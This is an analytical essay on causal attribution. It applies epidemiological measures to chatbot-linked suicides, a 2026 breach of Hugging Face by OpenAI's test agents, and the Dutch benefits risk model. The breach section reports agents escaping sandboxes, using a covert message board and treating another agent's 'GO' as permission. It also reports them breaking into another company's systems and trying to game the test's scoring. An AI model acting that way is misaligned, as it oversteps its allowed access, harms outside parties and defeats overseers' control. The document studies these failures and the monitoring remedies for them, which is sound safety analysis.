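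Both sides in the Raine case rely on enabling conditions. The parents point to design decisions OpenAI made before their son opened the app. OpenAI points to his history and the people around him. Only OpenAI's argument about misuse concerns the final steps before his death. That argument resembles Hart and Honoré's choice principle, by which people trace a harm back to a deliberate act and no further. A wide view of causes can therefore help a defendant as much as a victim.

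### Component causes

In *Causes* (1976), the American epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman published a model that shows how both sides could be partly right. He drew each way of getting a disease as a pie whose slices are the component causes. The disease occurs when a pie is complete. A complete pie is one of Mackie's sufficient sets, but Rothman wanted to use the pies to count cases.

In 40 of 100 hypothetical suicides, the completed causal pie (the set of causes that together produced the death) contains long-standing suicidal thoughts, isolation and months of intense chatbot use. In another 30 it contains suicidal thoughts, isolation and a job loss, and in the last 30 it contains suicidal thoughts and a painful illness. If nobody had a second complete pie, removing the chatbot would have prevented 40 deaths, removing isolation 70, and removing the suicidal thoughts all 100. These three shares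 add up to 210 percent because most of the deaths involved more than one of these causes, and removing any one of them would have prevented the death.

So the shares of different causes don't have to add up to a fixed total. Evidence that Raine had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT doesn't reduce the chatbot's possible share. To show that ChatGPT made no difference, OpenAI would need evidence that other causes were sufficient without it, so that he would have died at the same time anyway. The family has a similar problem, because a transcript of harmful replies shows that a plausible cause was present, but not that the other causes would have been insufficient without it.

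### Relative risk and the attributable fraction

*Causal inference based on counterfactuals* (Höfler, 2005) defines a causal effect on one person as the difference between that person's outcome with an exposure and their outcome without it. Only one of these outcomes ever happens, so the difference can't be observed. Physical evidence sometimes identifies the cause, such as a bullet that matches a particular gun, but researchers usually have to compare groups and estimate an average effect.

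*Relative risk* (RR) is the risk among people exposed to a factor divided by the risk among people not exposed. Suppose that 18 in every 100,000 heavy chatbot users die by suicide in a year, compared with 12 in every 100,000 otherwise similar people. The relative risk is 18/12 = 1.5. If the link is causal, the *attributable fraction* among the exposed is

(RR − 1)/RR = 0.5/1.5 = 1/3,

so 6 of the 18 deaths would not have occurred that year without the heavy use. For the whole population the formula is

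*p*(RR − 1)/RR,

where *p* is the share of all cases that were exposed. If heavy users made up 30 percent of all suicides, the fraction would be 0.3 × 1/3, or 10 percent. (These numbers are invented. Nobody has a reliable relative risk for chatbots and suicide.)

Both formulas depend on what "not exposed" means. Höfler points out that a trial of a drug against a placebo estimates a different effect from a trial against an older drug. Chatbot use could be compared with using no chatbot, using a search engine, or using the same chatbot with better safeguards. The lawsuits are mostly about the last comparison, since the families object to particular design choices. Even a perfect study of users and non-users would not settle that dispute.

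### The doubling-of-risk rule

In an American civil case, the claimant must show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm, which means a probability above 50 percent. The attributable fraction exceeds one half exactly when the relative risk exceeds 2, and some courts have concluded from this that a relative risk above 2 proves causation in the individual case. In *Cook v. United States* (1982), a federal court in California applied this rule to people who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after a swine flu vaccination. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* lists many such decisions, along with two radiation cases in which appeals courts overturned or rejected similar reasoning.

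The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins objected in the late 1980s that the rule confuses two quantities. The attributable fraction counts cases that would not have occurred during the study period without the exposure. The probability of causation should also include cases that would have occurred anyway, but later. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives an example with two pairs of twins. A is exposed and dies during the study. A's unexposed twin also dies during the study, but later. B is exposed, and both B and B's unexposed twin survive. One of the two exposed people and one of the two unexposed people die, so the relative risk is 1 and the attributable fraction is zero. But the exposure made A die earlier, so it caused the only death in the exposed group.

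The attributable fraction is therefore a minimum if the exposure never protects anyone. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean smoking case, explains that a relative risk well below 2 does not show that causation is unlikely. *Epidemiological evidence in proof of specific causation* likewise concludes that a relative risk above 2 is necessary only under restrictive biological assumptions. Yet *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose* (Greenland, 1999) found the error so common that it had entered judicial precedents and legislation.

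Schachtman Law, a blog by a lawyer who defends companies, replies that such objections may be true but the burden of proof stays with the claimant. If serious evidence shows that an exposure acts on a particular subgroup, researchers can study that subgroup, and the relative risk then applies again. This is a reasonable answer about who should lose when evidence is missing, but it doesn't make the attributable fraction equal to the probability of causation. A better-chosen subgroup can still contain deaths that the exposure only hastened.

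The objection matters a great deal for suicide. Someone who has had suicidal thoughts for years might have died later even without a chatbot, or might have recovered. Chatbots may also prevent some deaths by directing people to help. If they prevented as many deaths as they caused, the relative risk would be 1, even though some people would have died because of a chatbot.

In an individual case, the transcript is probably better evidence than any relative risk, because it records what the chatbot wrote, when, and how the person responded. It is much less conclusive than a bullet that matches a gun, but it is specific to the person who died. A relative risk is an average over people who may have little in common with that person.

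### Why this person, and why now

Epidemiologists have a separate study design for each of Mackie's two questions about skin cancer: why this man developed it, and why he developed it when he did.

In a *case-control* study, researchers compare people who died by suicide with similar people who did not, and look back at both groups' chatbot use. Suppose that 60 of 200 people who died had been heavy chatbot users, compared with 40 of 200 controls. The odds of heavy use are 60/140 among those who died and 40/160 among the controls, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.7. For an outcome as rare as suicide, the odds ratio is close to the relative risk. The design is practical because researchers don't have to follow millions of people to observe a few hundred deaths.

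A *case-crossover* study addresses the second question, using only people who had the outcome. The epidemiologist Malcolm Maclure introduced it in 1991. Researchers compare each person's exposure just before the event with their exposure at an earlier time. Donald Redelmeier and Robert Tibshirani used it in 1997 to study drivers who had crashed, and found that their risk of collision was about four times as high while using a mobile phone.

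A study of chatbots might compare the last day of each person's life with the same weekday one week earlier. If 30 people had a long session only on the last day and 15 had one only on the earlier day, the estimated relative risk is 30/15 = 2. People who had a long session on both days, or on neither, do not affect the result. The study compares each person with themselves, so childhood, genes and a long history of depression cannot distort the comparison.

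A case-crossover study also cancels out months of steady, dependent use, so it would miss the slow effect that the families allege. Nor does it control for a crisis that develops during the final week, which could lead someone to talk to a chatbot more. The study could therefore find that a chatbot triggered a death when the crisis explained both the death and the long session.

Chat logs are unusually good data for both designs because they have timestamps. But the companies hold the logs, and a study would have to link them to death records. In the Raine case, OpenAI gave the transcripts to the court under seal, and the family later asked to keep only part of them sealed. Those transcripts may help the court with one death, but researchers would need logs from many deaths.

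### Confounding by distress

Distressed people may seek out chatbots, and they are also more likely to die by suicide. Chatbot users could therefore have a higher suicide rate even if chatbots had no effect. Distress would then be a *confounder*, a third factor connected with both the exposure (chatbot use) and the outcome (suicide).

Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011), in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a chapter of the scientific manual for American federal judges, show how complete this illusion can be. In their invented study, drinkers have twice the risk of emphysema, a lung disease, that non-drinkers have:

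| Group | Risk among non-drinkers | Risk among drinkers | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3.4% | 6.9% | 2.0 |
| Smokers only | 8.1% | 8.1% | 1.0 |
| Non-smokers only | 1.9% | 2.0% | 1.0 |

Alcohol has no effect on emphysema in this example. Drinkers have more emphysema because 80 percent of them smoke, compared with 24 percent of non-drinkers. Splitting the sample by smoking makes the association disappear. Under the doubling rule, a court that had only the first row would have come close to blaming alcohol for the disease.

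Researchers could split chatbot users by distress in the same way, but distress is harder to handle than smoking. If long chatbot use makes people more distressed, then distress is also part of how the chatbot does harm, and holding it constant would hide some of that harm. Researchers would need to know how distressed people were before they started using the chatbot. Green and colleagues also warn against the opposite mistake of dismissing a finding because some unknown confounder is possible, as tobacco's defenders did for years. Researchers should instead ask whether a confounder strong enough to explain the finding is plausible, and such a confounder is clearly plausible for chatbots and suicide.

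Perlis and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 21,000 people for *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* and found that those who used generative AI daily had about 30 percent higher odds of at least moderate depressive symptoms. Because the survey was done at one point in time, it cannot establish whether the AI use or the symptoms came first.

Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, ran a randomised experiment with OpenAI. For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT by text or by voice, with different kinds of conversation. Those who used it more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But the experiment randomised only the type of use, and participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so this result is open to the same confounding as a survey. The experiment also had no group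 without a chatbot.

The clearest causal evidence concerns the benefits of chatbots. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders to either a chatbot called Therabot or a waiting list. After four weeks, depressive symptoms had fallen considerably more in the Therabot group. Therabot is a purpose-built therapy chatbot, and staff monitored its conversations, so the trial provides little evidence about how a general chatbot affects a teenager who uses it alone.

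RAND Corporation researchers tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude with questions about suicide and concluded that all three needed "further refinement" (Fortune, 2025). The study measured the chatbots' replies, not their effects on users. None of these four studies measured deaths by suicide.

### What OpenAI's figures on suicidal planning cannot show

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That was about 1.2 million of its roughly 800 million weekly users. The number measures how many people in danger talk to ChatGPT and would be large even if every one of those conversations helped, so the many readers who took it as a measure of harm misread it.

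The figure also does not show whether users are more suicidal than other people. About 1.4 percent of American adults make a suicide plan in a given year, according to federal surveys, but a weekly figure cannot be converted into a yearly one. If the same people showed these signs every week, the yearly figure would also be 0.15 percent. If different people showed them each week, it would be 52 × 0.15 = 7.8 percent. The true number could be anywhere in that range, from well below the American rate to several times higher. The weekly figure is also subject to measurement error, because OpenAI detects the signs automatically and such conversations are rare. The company could narrow the range considerably by publishing how many different users show the signs over a year.

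### The deaths that would happen anyway

About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, and ChatGPT now has about 1.2 billion weekly users. If those users resemble the world population and ChatGPT has no effect on them, the number who die by suicide in a year is

1,200,000,000 × 9/100,000 = 108,000.

That is more than 2,000 a week. These people used ChatGPT every week, so most of them will have used it shortly before they died, and some will have talked to it about suicide.

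The assumption that ChatGPT users resemble the world population is only roughly right. Young children rarely use ChatGPT and very rarely die by suicide, which suggests a higher suicide rate among users than in the world population. Differences between countries could move the rate in either direction. At 6 per 100,000, the expected number of suicides would be 72,000, and at 14 per 100,000 it would be 168,000. The argument holds at any of these rates.

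If ChatGPT raised its users' suicide risk by 1 percent, it would add about 1,080 deaths a year. No list of cases could reveal them, because nothing would distinguish them from the other 108,000. Even if all 50 lawsuits that lawyers expected concerned deaths that ChatGPT had caused, they would account for less than 5 percent of one year's additional deaths. The number of lawsuits is almost no evidence about the size of the effect, because 50 could just as easily arise if ChatGPT had no effect. There would still be 108,000 bereaved families, and some of them would find disturbing transcripts.

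National statistics would not reveal it either, because an increase of 1,080 in a total of 108,000 is only 1 percent, and researchers don't know the expected number that precisely. Suicide rates often change by more than 1 percent for other reasons. In the United States, the number of suicides rose by nearly 5 percent between 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If researchers knew the expected number exactly, the increase would stand out, because chance alone moves a total of that size by only about 330 in a typical year.

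A 1 percent fall would be just as hard to see. It would mean 1,080 fewer deaths, and nobody files a lawsuit or an incident report about a death that did not happen. Lists of cases, which cannot measure harm, are therefore also biased towards finding it.

With a relative risk of 1.01, the attributable fraction is 0.01/1.01, just under 1 percent. Under the doubling rule, all 109,080 families would lose their cases if this statistic were their only evidence, although about 1,080 of them would have a valid claim. That may be unavoidable for a court, but a regulator who used the same rule would ignore more than a thousand preventable deaths a year.

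### Causes of cases and causes of incidence

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose gave the classic account of this gap in *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985). He separated the causes of cases, which explain why some people in a population fall ill and others do not, from the causes of incidence, which explain the population's overall rate of illness. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, he wrote, studies of individuals would suggest that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Smoking would cause most of the cases, but it could not explain why some people got cancer and others did not.

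A chatbot's default settings can work in the same way. If every user gets the same memory feature, the same agreeable manner and the same weak safeguards, a comparison between users will pick out factors that vary, such as depression, isolation or a family conflict. Those findings would be true and would fit OpenAI's account of the Raine case, but they would not show that the design was harmless. Cheng and Novick's participants likewise overlooked factors that never varied.

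Rose also noticed that a small risk to many people can produce more cases than a large risk to a few. In the 1 percent example, each user's yearly risk rises by less than one in a million. No user would have reason to worry about an increase that small. A safeguard aimed only at people who show signs of planning might miss many of the deaths, while a change to the defaults would reach everyone and could help or harm them.

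Researchers can detect the effect of a default only if it varies, and companies change their products often enough to provide some variation. OpenAI announced plans to refine its blocking of harmful content on the day the Raines sued, and Character.AI ended open-ended chats for users under 18 in November 2025. Both companies acted without an estimate of relative risk, which suggests that individual cases can prompt prevention well before epidemiologists have an answer. When a company introduces a safeguard for everyone at once, it is very hard to find out whether the change saved lives.

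OpenAI could instead give the safeguard first to a random half of its users. Distress would then be about equally common in both halves, and confounding would largely disappear. But the trial would need about 4 million people in each half for a year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent fall in suicides, assuming 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year and the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting a 1 percent fall would take about 1.7 billion people in each half, more than ChatGPT's entire user base. OpenAI has enough users for the smaller trial, but it would also have to find out who had died, and withholding a promising safeguard from some users would have to be ethical.

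## The 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

OpenAI has published enough figures about a different kind of incident to calculate two relative risks. In July 2026, AI agents that the company was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line, to work through a task in many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI ran these agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another.

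The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit one specified weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof.

### From May to August

The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report published with it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
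| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note on a shared software server, asking other agents for a missing file. Agents start to use the server as a message board |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server. Around this time an internal team notices an agent using the board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator access to the server. A monitoring tool raises an alert, and responders trace it to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
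| 4–6 July | The agents' activity crashes the server. OpenAI closes the known routes and rebuilds it, which erases the board |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet by a new route and set up a new board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16–21 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. An alert on 19 July leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it says so publicly two days later |
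| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports |

The agents got out through the shared server and collected login credentials that other people had left exposed online. They used these credentials together with previously unknown software flaws to take over some of Hugging Face's machines, then copied source code and a limited amount of private data.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), counts roughly 1,200 agents on the July board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. About 95 percent of those involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and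 the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which its customers use.

### Cheating and intrusion

The direct mechanisms were cheating on the tasks and intruding into another company's systems. Early accounts described the intrusion as a way to cheat. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scoring worked. Within hours of starting the July board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, which describes a second check on whether the agent got the flag through the intended weakness. They put most of their effort into making a cheat look legitimate. OpenAI's version of the test never included the second check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag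 it already had.

OpenAI still names the search for solutions online as a primary driver. As evidence against this, Wijk and colleagues cite the reasoning that 100 agents wrote as they joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. In that reasoning, 97 agents showed interest in the scorer, and 89 showed interest in solutions or in records of other attempts. An AI model classified the reasoning and the investigators had no time to check the results carefully, so it is hard to be confident about which motive came first. The motive matters for prevention because better protection for answer keys would do little about agents that already have the answers. Telling the agents how OpenAI really scored the test might have removed their reason for the attack, but it would also have made cheating trivial.

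### The conditions around the agents

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Some of these probably have no solution, because it is not always clear in advance whether a known weakness can be exploited. Agents still rarely gave up on a task. OpenAI had allowed some of them far more reasoning than its products offer, and agents that could reason for longer were more likely to end up on the board.

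OpenAI also ran the evaluations without its production safeguards. Some of this was deliberate and hard to avoid, since a test of how well a model can attack software is not much use if a filter blocks the attacks. That reason does not apply to monitoring, which would not have limited what the agents could do. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but they were not running on these evaluations.

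According to OpenAI, its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be somewhat generous, because OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to detect this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. Responders would also have had to act on the alert to prevent the breach. On 27 June, responders did receive an alert and correctly identified the improvised message board, but the run continued.

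That was the second missed warning, after the one in late May. The leaders who dealt with the July outage still did not know about the board or understand its significance. If somebody had stopped the training in May, the July agents might also have been less inclined to look for a channel like the board. OpenAI trained the research model while the board and the internet access existed, and its later review found that serious unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply over one of the training runs behind that model.

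The restart on 7 July is the most instructive of the four conditions. Engineers had just repaired the mechanism by blocking the route to administrator access, removing the shared credentials and rebuilding the server. They had not changed the unsolved tasks, the lack of monitoring or the model. A few minutes after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were on the internet again by another route. A more thorough repair might have held, such as cutting the agents off from the server altogether, which OpenAI later did. But the first repair addressed only the route the agents had used, and they had good reason and plenty of time to find another.

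### Applying a framework made for agents

Accident methods such as HFACS assume that a person was at the controls. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapted this tradition to AI agents and sorted causes into three groups:

| Group | What it covers | In the breach |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Choices in development that stay the same from one use to the next: training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools) | Training that rewarded tampering with infrastructure; a short, generic system prompt; no production filters |
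| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information in a particular use | Unsolved tasks; very large reasoning budgets; a shared server with undiscovered flaws; exposed credentials; messages from other agents |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly | A false belief about the scoring; decisions to continue outside the task; treating another agent's message as permission |

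Cognitive errors are the causes closest to the harm, and Ezell and colleagues hold that the other two groups cause them. The term describes flaws in what an agent does and writes, and does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

OpenAI's findings about training fit the first group. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way into the place where the original was stored, copied the library and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Such cheating became more common over the training runs behind the research model. This makes it plausible that training contributed, though OpenAI says only that it *may* have.

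The chains of thought are unusually informative about the third group. Ezell and colleagues tried their framework on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions in an email extract private data. From public information, they could not tell whether Copilot had failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or had recognised them and complied anyway. The equivalent question about the breach can mostly be answered from the transcripts. Agents often wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task and continued anyway. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another held back from running unauthorised code until a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation.

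Two of the three groups consist of enabling conditions, so an investigator who uses the framework has to look well past the last step. But the framework has no group for the organisation. An investigator can put the missing filters under scaffolding but has nowhere to put the warning in May that nobody escalated, the advice on 27 June or the decision to restart. Ezell and colleagues say that their list is not exhaustive, and HFACS, one of the models for their framework, has a level for organisational influences.

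OpenAI's remedies do reach that level. The company is writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, it now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It also requires chain-of-thought monitoring when its more capable models use tools in training or evaluations, and it is training agents to stop safely when a task is broken. Remedies beyond containment are probably necessary. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

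### Two attributable fractions

The 198 unsolved tasks were 22 percent of the test, but they made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Let *N* be the number of tasks discussed. Then 0.93*N* of the 198 unsolved tasks came up, and 0.07*N* of the other 700. The relative risk is

(0.93*N*/198)/(0.07*N*/700) = (0.93/198)/(0.07/700) ≈ 47.

*N* cancels out, so the calculation works without it. The share of cases that were exposed is 0.93, which gives an attributable fraction of

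0.93 × (47 − 1)/47 ≈ 0.91.

If tasks came onto the board because they were unsolved, about 91 percent of the discussed tasks would not have come up otherwise. At the rate of the other 700 tasks, the unsolved ones would have contributed only about 0.02*N* of the *N* discussed tasks, instead of 0.93*N*.

The second figure comes from a test that OpenAI built after the incident to measure how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. With the scaffolding and system prompt that customers get, this tendency could fall by a factor of more than 100. All the agents in the breach ran without that setup, so the share exposed is 1, and the fraction is at least

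(100 − 1)/100 = 0.99.

The two fractions add up to 190 percent, which is possible because one case can need both conditions, as with Rothman's pies. If both fractions described the same outcome, at least 0.91 + 0.99 − 1 = 90 percent of cases would have needed both, and OpenAI could have prevented those cases by changing either one. The fractions therefore cannot serve as shares of blame for the people who wrote the tasks and the people who chose the setup.

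The two describe different outcomes. The first concerns tasks that came up on a message board, and the second concerns a tendency measured in a later experiment. Neither outcome is the breach of Hugging Face, which was a single event.

Another problem with the first fraction is that it counts tasks rather than agents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, many of them on identical tasks, and a task counts as discussed whether one agent raised it or fifty did. The 93 percent is also ambiguous. If it refers to distinct tasks, agents can have discussed no more than about 213 of them, because there were only 198 unsolved tasks to make up that share. If it refers to mentions, then 47 is a ratio of amounts of discussion, not a relative risk.

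Difficulty and effort also confound the comparison, because unsolved tasks are harder than the others and agents work on them longer. OpenAI found that the chance of joining the board could rise with both difficulty and the amount of reasoning. If long effort leads agents to the board, then replacing the impossible tasks with very hard ones would prevent much less than 91 percent. However, agents make some of the extra effort because their task cannot be solved, so holding effort constant would hide part of the effect of impossibility. (Distress confounds studies of chatbots in the same way.) OpenAI could separate impossibility from difficulty and effort by giving agents equal budgets and tasks that look equally hard, only some of which have a solution.

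The unsolved tasks are also not the same set as the impossible ones. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended weakness, which would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks, well above the 198 unsolved. Some impossible tasks probably count as solved, perhaps because a model once got the flag by another route, which OpenAI's scoring would have accepted.

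Finally, 91 percent could be too low. Attributable fractions normally assume that one case does not cause another, but agents picked up behaviour from one another through the board. The agent that started the main July board had concluded that its own task was impossible and posted a request for help. Without that message, some agents with solvable tasks might never have joined.

The second fraction is better protected against confounding because it comes from an experiment whose setup OpenAI chose. But OpenAI called the experiments preliminary and wrote that the tendency "can drop" this far, which may not be the average result. It also did not identify the model it tested, referring only to "a model". The research model behind most of the attack was out of use by 25 July, so the experiment may well have used a different one.

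Both numbers are still useful as rough guides, though the exact percentages are not very reliable. A relative risk of 47 is so large that only extreme confounding could explain all of it, so the unsolved tasks very likely mattered.

### How the scope shaped the findings

Outsiders have checked the mechanisms in this case much more thoroughly than the conditions. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions for the investigation. Six covered the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment and collaboration. The seventh, which OpenAI asked to add, was whether the nature of ExploitGym had contributed. The agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards worked and how OpenAI had responded.

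The dates narrowed the inquiry further. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI had asked for an examination of 7 to 13 July only. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, gives the same period in a summary. In the full report, Wijk and colleagues give 26 June as the official start but add that virtually all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. They saw only one from before OpenAI wiped the first board. The inquiry's dates therefore excluded the warning in May. The alert of 27 June fell within the period given in the full report, but the inquiry's questions did not cover OpenAI's response to it.

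The 91-page report covers in detail what the agents wrote to one another but includes very little about why nobody stopped them, because OpenAI's decisions were outside the scope of the investigation. The investigators therefore never judged that those decisions mattered less, but someone who read only the report could easily conclude that the causes lay mostly in the agents and the test.

The inquiry was serious within its limits. METR took no payment, apart from free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and increased their material from about 285 transcripts to about 1,300. OpenAI had chosen the first set by searching for signs of intrusion, so the investigators could not use it to determine what share of agents joined the attack. The larger set covered nearly every agent that had used the board. Of the 533 agents active there before the attack,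 more than 90 percent took part.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the outside report. It limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty and withheld some details of how it trained the research model. The investigators said that nothing important to their conclusions was missing, except where they noted it.

### What critics say OpenAI left out

Soon after the breach, ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported the victim's demand for disclosure. OpenAI published its technical report in August. The software developer Simon Willison found that it mostly repeated the company's earlier talk at the Black Hat security conference, while the outside report had interesting new details.

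Forlini objected that the technical report left out the prompt OpenAI gave the agents, the kind of code evidence that Hugging Face had published about the same attack, and real examples of the agents' messages. The technical report does lack such examples, but OpenAI's shorter summary, published the same day, quotes many of the messages. Wijk and colleagues partly described the missing prompt. It told agents to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail, so the agents were not simply following a careless prompt.

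Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. To its credit, OpenAI has disclosed that this happened, but it has not explained why, which is the most important omission for understanding the enabling conditions. It has not said what the team that saw the board in May did with the information, or why the on-call staff let the run continue in June. The technical report covers only technical lessons, and OpenAI says there that a review of its processes is still under way. In the Uber case, federal investigators established that supervisors rarely watched the video of their operators. No outside body has published a comparable account of OpenAI, so it remains unclear whether the warnings failed because of workload, unclear responsibility or a considered judgement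 that the risk was small.

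## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parliamentary committees have examined the official decisions behind the childcare benefits scandal in far more detail than any outsider has examined OpenAI's. For about a decade, up to 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents over their childcare benefit, accusing many of them of fraud and demanding sums that could take years to pay off. From 2013 it used a risk-scoring model to choose which applications to check, and one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was Dutch. Most of the harm came from a repayment rule that was older than the model, although the case has become a standard example of harm from AI.

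According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, about 583,000 households receive childcare benefit. The government pays it in advance, and parents add their own contribution. People on low incomes receive the most, so they also have the most to repay if the tax authority's benefits department (hereafter "the agency") decides they were not entitled to it.

### All or nothing

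Suppose a mother received €10,000 in a year and paid €200 too little of her own contribution. The agency would set her benefit at zero and demand back the whole €10,000, which she had already spent on childcare, whereas a proportionate correction would have cost her roughly €200. A missing signature could also lead the agency to demand full repayment.

The House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) traced how this practice took hold even though the law did not explicitly require it. In 2009 the agency asked the government's lawyer whether it could set the benefit at zero when a parent had not paid the contribution. He replied that it could lower the benefit instead and should assess each case on its merits, though the strict reading was "arguable". The agency chose the strict reading, and the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, let it stand. The agency's choice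 then became a legal constraint. In 2012 a junior minister wanted to ask one group of parents only for their unpaid contributions, but after a new ruling his officials advised him that he could not legally do so. The court did not end the practice until October 2019.

Several other conditions made the rule more damaging:

- Parliament passed the 2005 benefits law without a hardship clause. The government had argued, in effect, that the agency needed to run like a machine.
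- In 2013 the media exposed a Bulgarian gang that had used fake addresses to claim housing and healthcare benefits. None of this concerned childcare, but the agency got €25 million for extra checks on benefits and had to earn it back every year by cutting incorrect awards.
- A new team, known as CAF, investigated childcare organisations, and the agency then stopped the benefits of whole groups of their clients. Senior officials assumed that 80 percent of such parents were in the wrong and 20 percent were not, but nobody had any figures to support this.
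- The agency readily decided that parents had shown malice or gross negligence, and it denied those parents a personal repayment plan. They had to repay in 24 monthly instalments and could lose their car or home.
- Parents could object, but the agency explained its decisions poorly, took far too long to answer, and did not keep the review independent of the official who had made the first decision.

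Most of these belong on the upper levels of an AcciMap. However, the committee's remit excluded risk profiles that used nationality, so the lack of findings about the model in its report does not show that the model mattered little. A second inquiry, the House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024), did cover the model. It found that nobody had statistically corrected the model for bias and that its use had led to unequal treatment and stigma. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) focused on the algorithm and called the use of nationality racial profiling.

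### What the model did

Every month from April 2013 to November 2019, the model scored new applications for childcare and rent benefit and changes to existing ones. It used several dozen indicators and learned their weights from examples of correct and incorrect applications. Staff then checked the applications with the highest scores. The model never decided who was entitled to benefits, but new applicants whose applications were selected got no money until staff had finished the check. Amnesty International objected that staff did not know why an application had scored highly, which made the human check a weak safeguard.

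The data protection authority ruled in 2020 that the indicator for Dutch citizenship was unlawful and discriminatory, and it fined the finance minister the following year. The junior finance minister disclosed in a letter to parliament that another indicator was also linked to nationality (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2022). It measured how long a person had held a Dutch citizen service number, to estimate how long they had been in the country.

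The same letter contains a but-for test of the citizenship indicator. Foreign nationality raised an applicant's chance of a check but could not trigger one on its own. The selected group also differed greatly from other recipients on many indicators, so changing one of them would probably not have spared a typical selected person. For example, only 23 percent of the people selected for childcare checks had a partner, compared with 86 percent of all recipients, according to the *Overzicht van de analyse op de uitkomsten van het risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, an annex to the letter.

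This argument is reasonable for the average selected parent. But some parents must have scored just above the cut-off, and their nationality could have determined whether they were selected. Nobody can count these parents because the agency cannot reconstruct the old scores. Discrimination is also wrong in itself, even if the check leaves the benefit unchanged, and the model was the proximate mechanism of that wrong.

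### How many parents came through the model

In 2024, the agency published its own count of the people selected by the model, in *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*. The best available figure for the group investigations comes from the government, which gave it in a debate in the House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer) during the 2019–2020 session.

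| Route | People affected | What is known about the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by the model for a childcare benefit check, 2014–2019 | 20,022 | The agency stopped the benefit of 9,108 and lowered that of 5,764; the government later recognised 4,451 as victims |
| Group investigations by CAF | About 9,000 in 170 cases | Includes people who received benefits but may not have suffered any harm |

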